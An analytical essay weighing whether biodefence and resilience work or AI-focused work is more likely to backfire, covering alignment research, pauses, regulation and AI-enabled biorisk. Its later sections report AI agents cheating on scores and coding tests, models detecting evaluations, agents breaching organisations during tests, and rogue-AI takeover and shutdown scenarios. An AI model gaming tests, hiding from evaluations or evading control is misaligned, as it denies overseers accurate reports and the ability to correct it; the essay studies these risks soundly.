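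Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were still making biological weapons too. He changed his mind only after touring American sites in December 1991 and finding no sign of a weapons programme. Much defensive research looks the same from outside as weapons research. The Biological Weapons Convention allows countries to keep dangerous agents for protective purposes, and it has no inspectors to check how they use them. In 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and a small germ factory to study the threat. The agencies called this work defensive, but the United States would probably have suspected a weapons programme if Russia had done the same.

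The Soviet case is weaker evidence against biodefence than it first appears. The United States made biological weapons until 1969, so Soviet suspicion did not begin with defensive research. Soviet scientists and generals also had their own reasons to want a large programme, including money and prestige. At most, American defensive work made an existing suspicion harder to dispel. Governments can also invent accusations, and avoiding sensitive research would not prevent that. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of developing weapons in Ukrainian public-health laboratories, and the UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that she knew of no such programme.

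Supporters of biodefence answer that openness can reduce the danger. Governments can put civilian agencies in charge, publish what they are doing and invite foreign scientists to take part. This probably helps, but it is least practical for the most sensitive projects, such as secret studies of possible weapons. Air filters in schools are very unlikely to cause the same alarm. A government could in principle use filters and respirators to protect its own people before attacking another country, but it couldn't use them to carry out the attack.

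### Complacency

People sometimes take more risks when they feel protected. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American car-safety rules had not reduced road deaths, because drivers who felt safer drove more dangerously. But when Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied American seat-belt laws in 2003, they found that belts saved lives and found no significant evidence that people drove less carefully. In the Bangladeshi mask trial described earlier, physical distancing was slightly more common in the villages where researchers promoted masks (29%) than in the others (24%), perhaps because the masks reminded people of the danger.

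Nobody can run a trial to test whether preparedness makes leaders more willing to risk nuclear war, but there is some reason for concern. In the early 1980s Thomas K. Jones, a senior Pentagon official, told the journalist Robert Scheer that most Americans could survive a nuclear war if they dug holes and covered them with doors and earth. The Reagan administration proposed spending $4.2 billion on civil defence, and critics objected that this would make such a war seem winnable. Mikhail Gorbachev later said that research on nuclear winter had strongly motivated him to act on disarmament. If fear of worldwide famine helps to restrain leaders, a credible plan for feeding people might weaken that restraint.

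A rough calculation shows how much a food plan would have to raise the chance of nuclear war to do more harm than good. Suppose a war would kill 400 million people directly and 5 billion through famine, and the plan would prevent half of the famine deaths. The total would fall from 5.4 billion to 2.9 billion, so the plan would save lives on average unless it made war at least 86% more likely. An increase that large seems very unlikely, since a food plan wouldn't protect a leader's cities from the bombs. But if the plan would prevent only 5% of the famine deaths, a 5% increase in the chance of war would cancel the benefit. Harm is therefore most likely when politicians believe in a plan that doesn't work.

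### Which measures are least likely to backfire?

The table ranks the main measures by their risk of causing serious harm. The ranking is a judgement based on the cases above, and it is least certain in the middle rows.

| Measure | Most plausible way to cause harm | Risk of backfiring |
|---|---|---|
| Clean indoor air | Carelessness; side effects such as ozone | Very low |
| Respirator stockpiles | Carelessness | Very low |
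| Stored food and food grown without sunlight | Making nuclear war look survivable; raising food prices if governments buy in a hurry | Low |
| Wastewater monitoring | False alarms | Low |
| Screening DNA orders | Revealing which sequences screeners look for | Low |
| Vaccine research with live pathogens | Accidents, dangerous insiders, foreign suspicion | Moderate |
| Public warnings about particular weapons | Giving someone the idea | Moderate; higher with more detail |
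| Collecting wild viruses and ranking their danger | Infected staff; a published list of possible weapons | Moderate to high |
| Making pathogens more dangerous in order to study them | Starting a pandemic | High |

Clean air and respirators are among the safest measures to develop. They work against almost any airborne pathogen, so nobody needs to grow a dangerous virus or publish a detailed account of an attack to develop them. The riskiest measures depend on detailed knowledge of particular threats, which is often what an attacker would need. Measures that work against many threats are therefore attractive because they are safer to develop, as well as because they protect more broadly.

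However, choosing only the safest measures would rule out some vaccine research, which belongs in the middle of the table. Vaccines have the best evidence of saving lives on a large scale, and a funder who refused to support any work with live pathogens would give up part of that defence. It would make more sense to fund the work in well-run laboratories and insist on safer methods where they exist.

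So the claim that preparedness seldom backfires is well supported for respirators, clean air and stored food, but poorly supported for some of the research that governments have funded as preparedness. The biosecurity tasks that Ajeya Cotra suggested to people leaving AI work are all in the safer part of the table, but someone who gives to "biosecurity" in general can't assume that their money will fund only safer work.

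## Why is it disputed whether AI-focused work helps?

The fifth premise of the argument for preparedness is that informed people disagree about whether much AI-focused work does good or harm. Some of the best evidence for this premise comes from Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance (the norms, laws and institutions that shape how societies develop and use AI). He was looking for projects to fund, so he had no reason to exaggerate how hard it was to find good ones.

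After hundreds of hours of discussion with experienced people in the field, Muehlhauser reported in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021) that there was "very little consensus on which intermediate goals are net-positive to pursue". Intermediate goals are things a funder could try to bring about on the way to a good outcome, such as slower investment in AI. The people he spoke to disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer. He thought there might be less agreement than a few years earlier, and that strategic consensus had been harder to reach than in biosecurity.

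This is one person's account of a small group, and it is only about AI governance. Muehlhauser also made exceptions for a few goals he thought were clearly worth pursuing, including particular lines of alignment research and making people more aware of how hard it is to be confident that a complex AI system is safe.

### Two views that recommend opposite actions

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, explained in the same year how well-meaning people could end up working against each other. His *How to make the best of the most important century?* describes two ways of thinking about advanced AI, the "caution" and "competition" frames.

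In the caution frame, the main danger is haste. Developers in a hurry might build AI systems with harmful goals of their own, or rival powers might compete for advantage until they go to war or one person gains permanent control. People who hold this view want to discourage governments and investors from putting large sums into AI, and to build trust between the major powers. In the competition frame, the most important issue is who develops advanced AI first, because that government or company will make the crucial decisions. People who hold this view want to speed up the countries and laboratories they trust, and they often favour a tougher foreign policy. The two groups would therefore disagree about whether a grant that helps a trusted laboratory move faster does good or harm.

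Karnofsky takes both the competition and caution frames seriously but worries that people will overrate competition, because helping the good side win is exciting and often lucrative, and because people tend to be overconfident about which side is good. The frames don't always conflict, since a cautious person might want one country to hurry now so that it has room to slow down later.

Much of the disagreement comes from different views about how hard alignment is. It matters a great deal who builds advanced AI first if alignment is easy, because they will probably control it, but much less if alignment is very hard, because nobody will. Karnofsky cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Some respondents put the chance that alignment problems would drastically worsen the future below 5%, and others above 95%.

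He lists four activities that he thinks help in either frame: alignment research, research on strategic questions, making governments more thoughtful and inclusive, and building a community of people who take these issues seriously. Almost everyone wants better government, but few people know how to bring it about. Community-building is riskier than it looks, because someone who becomes convinced that AI will transform the world may decide to build it. Dario Amodei was working on AI risks in 2016 and later co-founded Anthropic, now a leading AI developer. People who disagree about whether Anthropic has made the world safer will also disagree about whether it is good to inspire more founders like him.

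### Is AI safer if it arrives later?

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, gives a simple way to assess whether slower AI progress is safer. He treats the arrival of superintelligence as a single dangerous step, which becomes less dangerous as alignment researchers learn more. Other existential risks, such as nuclear war, build up every year, and a well-aligned superintelligence could largely remove them. A one-year delay therefore reduces total risk if it lowers the risk from AI by more percentage points than it adds in other existential risk.

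McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of research would lower this by about 1 percentage point. Natural disasters add about 0.0001 points of risk a year. Even if all other causes together had a 10% chance of ending humanity's prospects over a century, they would add about 0.1 points a year, so on these numbers delaying superintelligence is clearly worthwhile.

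But r is a guess, because nobody knows how to measure it, and most of the dispute about speed is about its value. It could be close to zero if researchers can't learn much from the systems they have. It could even be negative if computer chips accumulate during the delay and allow a sudden jump in ability afterwards (a "hardware overhang"), or if a less careful developer takes the lead.

### Alignment research that also improves products

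A method that makes an AI system do what people want should make it less likely to do something terrible. It may also make the system easier to sell, which brings in money for building stronger systems. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) calls such side effects "capabilities externalities" and gives truthfulness as an example. A model can become more truthful just by getting more questions right, which is ordinary progress in AI. For a clear gain in safety, researchers should instead work on honesty, or on making the model's stated confidence match its accuracy.

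A well-known case of such spillover involves the first alignment project on Karnofsky's list of helpful work, which was training AI systems on human feedback about their summaries. OpenAI used the same general method to train ChatGPT, whose release in November 2022 helped set off a commercial race. It is hard to say how much alignment researchers contributed to that race, because companies wanted usable chatbots and would probably have developed something similar before long.

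Even a short acceleration of AI progress could matter. If a year's delay lowers risk by 1 point, as McAleese guesses, a project that lowers AI risk by 0.01 points does more harm than good if it also brings superintelligence forward by more than about four days. Such acceleration matters less to people who think a delay lowers risk by much less.

Alignment research can also do harm by reassuring people. *Representation Engineering* (2023) describes ways to read and adjust a model's internal workings. It argues that this improves control without making the model broadly more capable, but acknowledges that people might become less worried about deceptive AI and that companies or countries might then race harder to develop it.

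There is a good case that alignment research is unlikely to backfire. Developers already have strong commercial reasons to make their products useful, so a safety researcher usually adds little to that effort. Much alignment work, such as looking for signs of deception, has limited commercial value. Its results can also be alarming, which gives people a reason to slow AI development. Perhaps most importantly, extra time reduces the risk from AI mainly if somebody uses it to work on alignment, and a country that wins the AI race gains little from a system it can't control.

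That case assumes that alignment research can succeed. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some of the most encouraging recent evidence. It tested whether AI agents could find ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour that researchers already know how to measure. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round a model's safeguards.

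For each behaviour, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

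Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five such tests using a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on any one test scored zero overall. The agents could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. A method failed if it made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had not been told about. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each spent up to eight hours on ideas for seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents'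 score was the best of about 150 attempts. In comparison runs on sycophancy, the full system closed only 23% to 29% of the gap.

In a more realistic test, a single agent running on a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on only about 2,400 examples, that early version scored 65% on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. However, the agent had been optimising for this audit score, so the comparison probably overstates how well the agent's data worked. Two of the three researchers are affiliated with Anthropic, which sells these models.

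These results are good evidence that researchers can reduce known failures quickly and with few resources. They provide little evidence about spillover, because Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model less capable but not ones that made it more capable. They also provide little evidence about failures that nobody can yet measure.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, are mainly concerned about unmeasured failures. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they warn that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if the AI agents doing it aren't trying to deceive anyone. Developers can't release a potentially catastrophic system to see what it does, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, which people may misjudge. Agents trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers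 miss.

Combining evidence from several tests is also hard. Suppose each of five tests has a 10% chance of passing a dangerous system. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five pass it is 1 in 100,000. But if there is a 5% chance that the tests share a flaw that makes them all pass the system, the chance is at least 5%, which is 5,000 times as high.

There is already some sign of the problem. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when coding tasks were impossible.

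The two papers are compatible, since Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly because work on them is safer to automate. Together they support funding alignment research while being careful about what to conclude from it. Fixing a known failure very likely helps, but a company that treats the fix as proof of safety may cancel out the benefit.

### Founding or joining a safety-minded laboratory

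The disagreement is sharper about building advanced AI in order to make it safer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company can publish safety methods for others to use and show that responsible practices are affordable. It can also put pressure on rivals by attracting staff who care about those practices. He asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so.

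Amodei also concedes the main objection, that the strategy works best for the leading company but "being ahead also accelerates the field". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore draws other companies into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to adopt its safety practices. He thinks this is a poor trade because he considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can still influence others from second place.

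The evidence doesn't settle whether AI-focused work helps. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI soon made a similar commitment, which is what a race to the top should look like. But nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced if Anthropic had never existed, and Amodei's evidence about recruitment is his own recollection.

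The choice is somewhat easier for an individual. Someone who takes a security job at a laboratory that will exist anyway probably makes it safer, but working to make its models more capable helps only if the whole race-to-the-top argument is right.

### Evaluations and incident reporting

Testing models and reporting accidents helps people on both sides of the argument about how fast AI should advance, because both need to know what the systems can do. Such reports have also changed decisions. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives an incident at OpenAI as one of two reasons he now wants slower progress. The other is AI's growing role in building its own successors. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an incident with an unreleased model.

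Tests of AI systems can do direct harm if laboratories run them carelessly. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* describes how AI agents breached real organisations during laboratories' own tests in 2026. These breaches are the AI equivalent of a laboratory leak. They are a reason to make testing safer but only a weak reason to test less, since a system that behaves this way in a test could do the same or worse after release.

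False reassurance is harder to prevent, because a company can train a model until it passes a familiar test and then advertise the result. Independent evaluators with good access reduce this danger because they can see how the company trained the model as well as how the model performed. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators' value depends on whether they can publish bad results and whether anyone has to act on them.

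### Regulation and pauses

Pausing AI development can lower or raise the risk of catastrophe, depending on who pauses. Suppose a careful developer has a 70% chance of building superintelligence first and a careless one has a 30% chance. The careful developer's system would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the careless one's would have a 20% chance. The overall risk is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 13%. If both pause for a year and each system's risk falls by 1 percentage point, the overall risk falls to 12%. If only the careful developer pauses, and its chance of being first drops to 50%, the overall risk rises to 0.5 × 9% + 0.5 × 20% = 14.5%.

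These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why people with the same fears can disagree about a pause. OpenAI says its pause in September came at "a real competitive cost", according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date, so outsiders can't check whether the delay was real. A rival that can't check has little reason to pause in return.

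The case for a pause also depends on its timing. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too simple to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In McAleese's terms, he believes r has risen. His argument is reasonable, but his company spent those years building AI models.

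Regulation includes much milder measures than a pause. In his second essay, Amodei proposes a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems building their successors, and limits on the overall pace of progress. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that the law might require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one. Required risk assessments seem unlikely to make AI more dangerous, though they could burden smaller companies or become a formality. Limits on pace have all the problems of a pause if they cover only some of the leading developers.

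At the other extreme, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed permanently outlawing superintelligence. Amodei rejects even a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely. A ban that worked worldwide could be one of the best policies available if he is wrong about safety, but it would give up enormous benefits if he is right. A ban that only some countries obeyed could be worse than either outcome.

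### How far agreement had grown by late 2026

Opinion among the people building AI has moved a long way towards the view that slower progress would be safer. On 28 July 2026, staff at leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call to slow down. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

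The staff statement is more modest than these numbers might suggest. Its signatories say the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace, and they ask the American government to support an international effort to develop them (Fortune, 2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories don't call for a stop or a pause. People can want the ability to slow down while unsure whether to use it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view that a slowdown may be necessary but that any laboratory acting alone would put itself at too great a disadvantage.

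There is less agreement about how to slow down. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI wants laboratories to agree on limits among themselves, while Amodei wants a law that would let public agencies or licensed outsiders block a model. OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be or who would check that companies comply.

Governments still lean towards treating AI development as a competition. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amodei wants American companies to slow down together, but according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips so that it can't overtake them.

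This is a real change since 2021, but it doesn't disprove Muehlhauser's report, because the signatories mostly build AI, whereas he was describing specialists in longtermist governance. The companies' leaders also have commercial interests. Shared limits could protect firms that are already ahead, and Anthropic sold shares to the public less than two weeks before Amodei's second essay. But many of these people would have made more money by racing ahead, so their support for slowing down probably deserves some weight.

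### Which AI work has a contested sign?

The table gives a judgement based on the arguments above. It assumes that people do the work competently.

| Kind of work | Do informed people disagree about its sign? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and independent evaluations | Little | Useful whether AI should go faster or slower; the tests need to be safe |
| Alignment research with little commercial value | Little | Both frames need it; the main danger is false reassurance |
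| Developing ways to verify limits on AI | Little | Gives governments an option without forcing them to use it |
| Laws requiring risk assessments and audits | Somewhat | May add cost without adding much safety |
| Alignment research that improves products | Somewhat | May bring dangerous systems forward |
| A verified slowdown by all leading developers | Somewhat, but less than in 2021 | Delays benefits; depends on what people do with the time |
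| Founding a safety-minded laboratory, or making its models more capable | A great deal | May improve standards or intensify the race |
| A pause by one laboratory or country | A great deal | May hand the lead to someone less careful |
| A permanent ban on superintelligence | A great deal | Depends on how hard alignment is and whether every country would obey |
| Helping a favoured country or company go faster | A great deal | The two frames give opposite answers |

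The fifth premise is therefore true of several influential kinds of AI work, including some of the best funded and most prominent. It is mostly false of the first three rows. Work in those rows could still have hidden side effects, as in DiGiovanni's example of safety work that makes a great-power war more likely, but so could preparedness work. A donor who wants work that is unlikely to do net harm can fund evaluations, incident reporting or research on deception without leaving AI. The evidence that these projects reduce the chance of catastrophe is weaker than the evidence that a respirator filters air, but nobody has shown that a respirator stockpile reduces the chance of extinction either.

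## How does fast AI progress change the comparison?

If AI progress is fast, the value of a preparedness project depends heavily on how soon it takes effect. A respirator that keeps for ten years is a sensible purchase if the next few decades resemble the last few, but many people who work on AI expect them to be very different. They think AI systems may soon match people at most intellectual work and then speed up research of every kind, including research on AI, a process they call an intelligence explosion.

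### Why fast progress might favour AI work

People can only shape the arrival of advanced AI before it happens. If superintelligence comes in 2030, a researcher who starts working on alignment in 2032 will be too late. That makes AI work urgent, and if advanced AI arrives soon, preparedness work also has less time to do good.

Suppose there is a 1% chance of a catastrophic pandemic each year, and a stockpile of protective equipment would prevent half of them. Over 30 years the stockpile would prevent 0.15 pandemics on average (30 × 0.01 × 0.5). But suppose superintelligence arrives after five years, and then either makes pandemics easy to stop or takes control of the future from humans. The stockpile would then matter for only five years and prevent 0.025 pandemics, a sixth as many. If AI also made pandemics easier to start, and the yearly chance rose to 6%, the stockpile would prevent 0.15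 in those five years, the same as over 30 years at 1%. So faster AI progress makes preparedness less valuable only if it shortens the period in which the stockpile matters by a larger factor than it raises the yearly risk.

AI might also take over much biodefence work. In May 2026 OpenAI began sponsoring vetted outside developers to build pandemic defences with GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* that the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations is using the model to work towards vaccines within 100 days, including one for a strain of Ebola that has no licensed vaccine. If such models improve quickly, a biologist may spend five years designing a vaccine that an AI could by then design in a week.

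That is a reason to be wary of slow research projects, but it hardly applies to stockpiles and factories. A better respirator design can't protect a population until someone has made millions of copies. William MacAskill points out that even if AI invented thousands of drugs, companies would still have to test them on people and satisfy regulators.

### MacAskill, 80,000 Hours and Ord

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said he had moved to AGI preparedness mainly because of progress in AI. He had come to take seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, with an intelligence explosion soon after. He asks people to imagine a century of technological change happening in a decade, while the people in government think no faster than before. If that had begun in 1925, the bombing of Hiroshima would have come about three months after the start of the Manhattan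 Project, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted little more than a day.

He also changed his mind about how to forecast. In 2017 he doubted that we live at an especially important time, partly because that would be such a coincidence and partly because technological progress had been steady for a century. He has since informally compared this kind of reasoning with forecasts based on how things work in detail, and thinks the detailed forecasts did better on COVID-19, vaccines, solar power and AI. But he wishes he had kept a formal record, and admits that superforecasters, people with excellent records of prediction, don't share many of his views. Remembered successes are weaker evidence than a scored list, because misses are easy to forget.

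His other reasons were more personal. Early work on misaligned AI had proved far more influential than he expected when he attended seminars on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and he hoped to do similarly influential early work on other neglected problems. He also thought that messy, big-picture questions suited a philosopher, which is a reason that doesn't apply to an engineer who could design air filters.

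MacAskill is looking for neglected problems about as important as AI takeover or engineered viruses, so he still ranks engineered viruses among the largest dangers. He thinks people can leave many problems, but not all, for an aligned superintelligence to solve. They can't leave engineered pandemics for later, because one might strike before superintelligence arrives.

80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, made a similar change in 2025. It announced that it would focus its new work on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well, while keeping its existing advice on other problems available. It thought that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030, that the risks were serious, and that too few people were working on them. An organisation may do more good by specialising even if its readers should work on a range of problems, so this decision is only weak evidence that a particular reader should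 leave biosecurity.

Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, argues that people should plan for a broad range of dates when AI might transform the world, because nobody has enough evidence to say when it will. An early arrival deserves special attention because the world would be least ready for it. But if AI takes longer, slower projects, such as building new fields of research, will have time to produce results.

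A simple calculation supports Ord. Someone who sees a 40% chance that superintelligence will arrive before a ten-year project is finished should discount the project's value by about 40%, but not dismiss it entirely. If the finished project would do twice as much good as a quick one, its expected value is still 20% higher (0.6 × 2 = 1.2). Ord's approach also suits some preparedness work, since a respirator bought in 2027 could be useful whether superintelligence arrives in 2030 or much later.

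### Does AI make biological attacks easier?

In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published the most direct test so far of "uplift", the extra help that someone gets from AI. In their randomised trial, 153 novices attempted five laboratory tasks, either with AI models from mid-2025 or with the internet but no AI. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the other group, or about four people and five people if the groups were nearly equal in size. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, participants often named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

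So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. In an analysis they added afterwards, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chances. If the same factor applied to each of three independent steps, AI could multiply the chance of completing all three by between 0.4 and 18. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It is much weaker evidence about smaller effects, and AI models have improved a great deal since then.

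Novices may also be the wrong people to study. Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in January 2026 that he expects AI to help people in the middle most, such as scientists with a PhD in one relevant field. This is because complete beginners may fail however much help they get, and the best-equipped state programmes may not need it.

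There is some evidence for this. Moulange reports that in Anthropic's tests, biologists with PhDs gained little from Claude 3.7 Sonnet but a meaningful amount from Claude 4 Opus. With Claude 4.5 Opus, they came close to a danger threshold the company had set in advance. The Virology Capabilities Test is a written test on troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Expert virologists scored 22% on questions in their own specialities and teams of experts scored about 40%, while the best AI model of early 2025 scored about 45%. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) also cites controlled trials in which AI strengthened the plans of people with modest scientific backgrounds.

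These findings don't necessarily contradict Hong and colleagues, because AI may be better at helping people plan and find mistakes than at teaching them hands-on skills. But someone with good written answers would still have much to do to make a working weapon.

Developers have become more cautious in their safety reports. In December 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it applied stricter safeguards because of the model's abilities, but said it was unsure how test results would translate into real danger. Transformer also reports that models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them, which makes the results harder to trust. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic had withheld protein design and other biology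 research abilities from general users of its most capable model. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at the research organisation RAND, said in the article that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds.

None of this evidence gives the probability of an attack. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Guerra explains that getting information from a model is one small step in a long process, and that the risk is very hard to test from beginning to end. The probability also depends on motive. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedical science each year, yet the 2001 anthrax letters are still the deadliest biological attack in modern American history. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University, quoted in Transformer, counts fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history. That is too few to show whether lack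 of skill has been the main obstacle. If it has, even a small uplift for many people could be very dangerous, but a large uplift might change little if most capable people don't want to carry out an attack.

Moulange put the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026 at 1–2%, in line with a survey of experts by the Forecasting Research Institute, and expected it to rise. Even if it stayed at 1.5% a year, the chance of at least one such pandemic within a decade would be 14%. Moulange's estimate is a judgement, and the pandemic might fall far short of an existential catastrophe. But someone who accepts the estimate has a strong reason to want defences soon, especially because AI companies can't control every model. Anyone can download and modify open-weight models, and Guerra's team found it easy and cheap to remove the safeguards from several of them.

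The best defences depend on what AI makes possible. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* argues that current tools can help moderately skilled people alter existing viruses but can't invent entirely new ones. On that view, the near-term danger resembles natural pandemics, and ordinary defences against known viruses matter most. Kevin Esvelt warns that AI could eventually defeat vaccines, which would favour clean air and respirators instead. A funder who doesn't know how quickly AI will improve has a reason to pay for both.

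### Would biodefence stop a hostile AI?

Wiblin says people who worry about misaligned AI commonly think a superintelligence could create so many pandemics, or even mirror bacteria, that no defence would make a meaningful difference. If so, biodefence would fail in the scenario that worries them most.

Moulange thinks this skips too many steps. A superintelligence would still need genetic material, a laboratory, equipment and probably people, and defenders could block its access to each. DNA suppliers could use slightly older AI systems to recognise dangerous orders. An AI might manipulate scientists into helping it, as Soviet leaders misled some of the people in their weapons programme, but that would add another step that could fail. He thinks people who believe other parts of AI safety are solvable should be equally willing to believe biological defences can help.

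Fast AI progress makes biodefence less useful against a hostile AI, though it may make biodefence more urgent against human attackers. If an AI becomes far more capable than humans within weeks, it may find a way round any defence people have built. If progress is gradual, a rogue system may be only slightly ahead of human experts, and it will have to compete with many people and other AI systems. Each defence would then reduce its chance of success, and might deter it from trying.

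Ajeya Cotra was right that biodefence could help against a misaligned AI, but an AI that can't use a pandemic may try to take over another way. How much biodefence helps therefore depends on how well people defend against the alternatives. Suppose the AI's best plan relies on a pandemic and has a 60% chance of success, while its best alternative has a 40% chance. Perfect biodefence would then reduce the chance of a takeover by only 20 percentage points.

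### Resilience as a form of AI safety

People who work on AI risk often call this approach "societal resilience". Transformer's *The quest to build better defenses for AI risks* explains that people can learn to deal with common harms, such as scams, after they appear. But a single successful biological attack could kill millions, so defenders may not get the chance to learn from a first attack before it does great harm. Experts told Transformer that most defences would take six months to several years to expand. If governments wait for proof that AI can help someone start a pandemic, they may have too little time to prepare.

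Resilience could also make it easier to stop a rogue AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) considers how to respond once an AI system is operating outside anyone's control. Authorities could contain it by shutting down the infrastructure it depends on, including data centres, networks, factories and the power supply. The most drastic shutdowns could disrupt food, water and medicine for billions of people, so leaders might hesitate until it was too late. If societies had prepared to live through a shutdown, leaders might act sooner.

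A rough calculation shows why preparation matters. Suppose a shutdown would kill 400 million people but would certainly stop a rogue AI that would otherwise kill all 8 billion. Ordering the shutdown would save lives on average only if the threat had more than a 5% chance of being real (400 million ÷ 8 billion). If backup supplies of food and medicine cut the shutdown's death toll to 40 million, the threshold would fall to 0.5%.

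The backup plans for losing electricity and industry would therefore also help with AI safety. But a lower threshold would also lead to more false alarms, and each one could kill tens of millions of people. Gruetzemacher's other kind of resilience avoids this problem by using physical limits, such as power controls that only people can operate, to make it harder for an AI to take control in the first place. He argues that this work is easier to agree on politically than a pause and could begin immediately. He also thinks both kinds of resilience could deter an AI from attempting a takeover. These arguments are plausible, but nobody has tested them in a real emergency.

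A strategy that RAND (2026) published in August joins the two fields more directly, combining nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. According to an October RAND podcast (2026), the strategy concentrates on disasters at least ten times as large as COVID-19.

| Purpose | Number of measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Limit access to dangerous information and AI tools | 3 | Safeguards on open models; access only for approved users |
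| Limit access to biological materials | 1 | Screening orders and customers |
| Deter attackers | 3 | Early warning, identifying who is responsible, rapid response to outbreaks |
| Detect misuse | 2 | Monitoring how people use AI models; sharing warning signs |

The four measures in the second and third rows resemble work that biosecurity funders might support even without AI. The other five mostly concern AI. RAND wants both kinds because different attackers have different weaknesses. Controls on materials and information may stop an individual with few resources, but a state could get round them and might only hold back if it expected the attack to fail or expected to be identified. RAND judges that the nine measures together could meaningfully reduce the risk, although several would lose their effectiveness if the United States acted alone.

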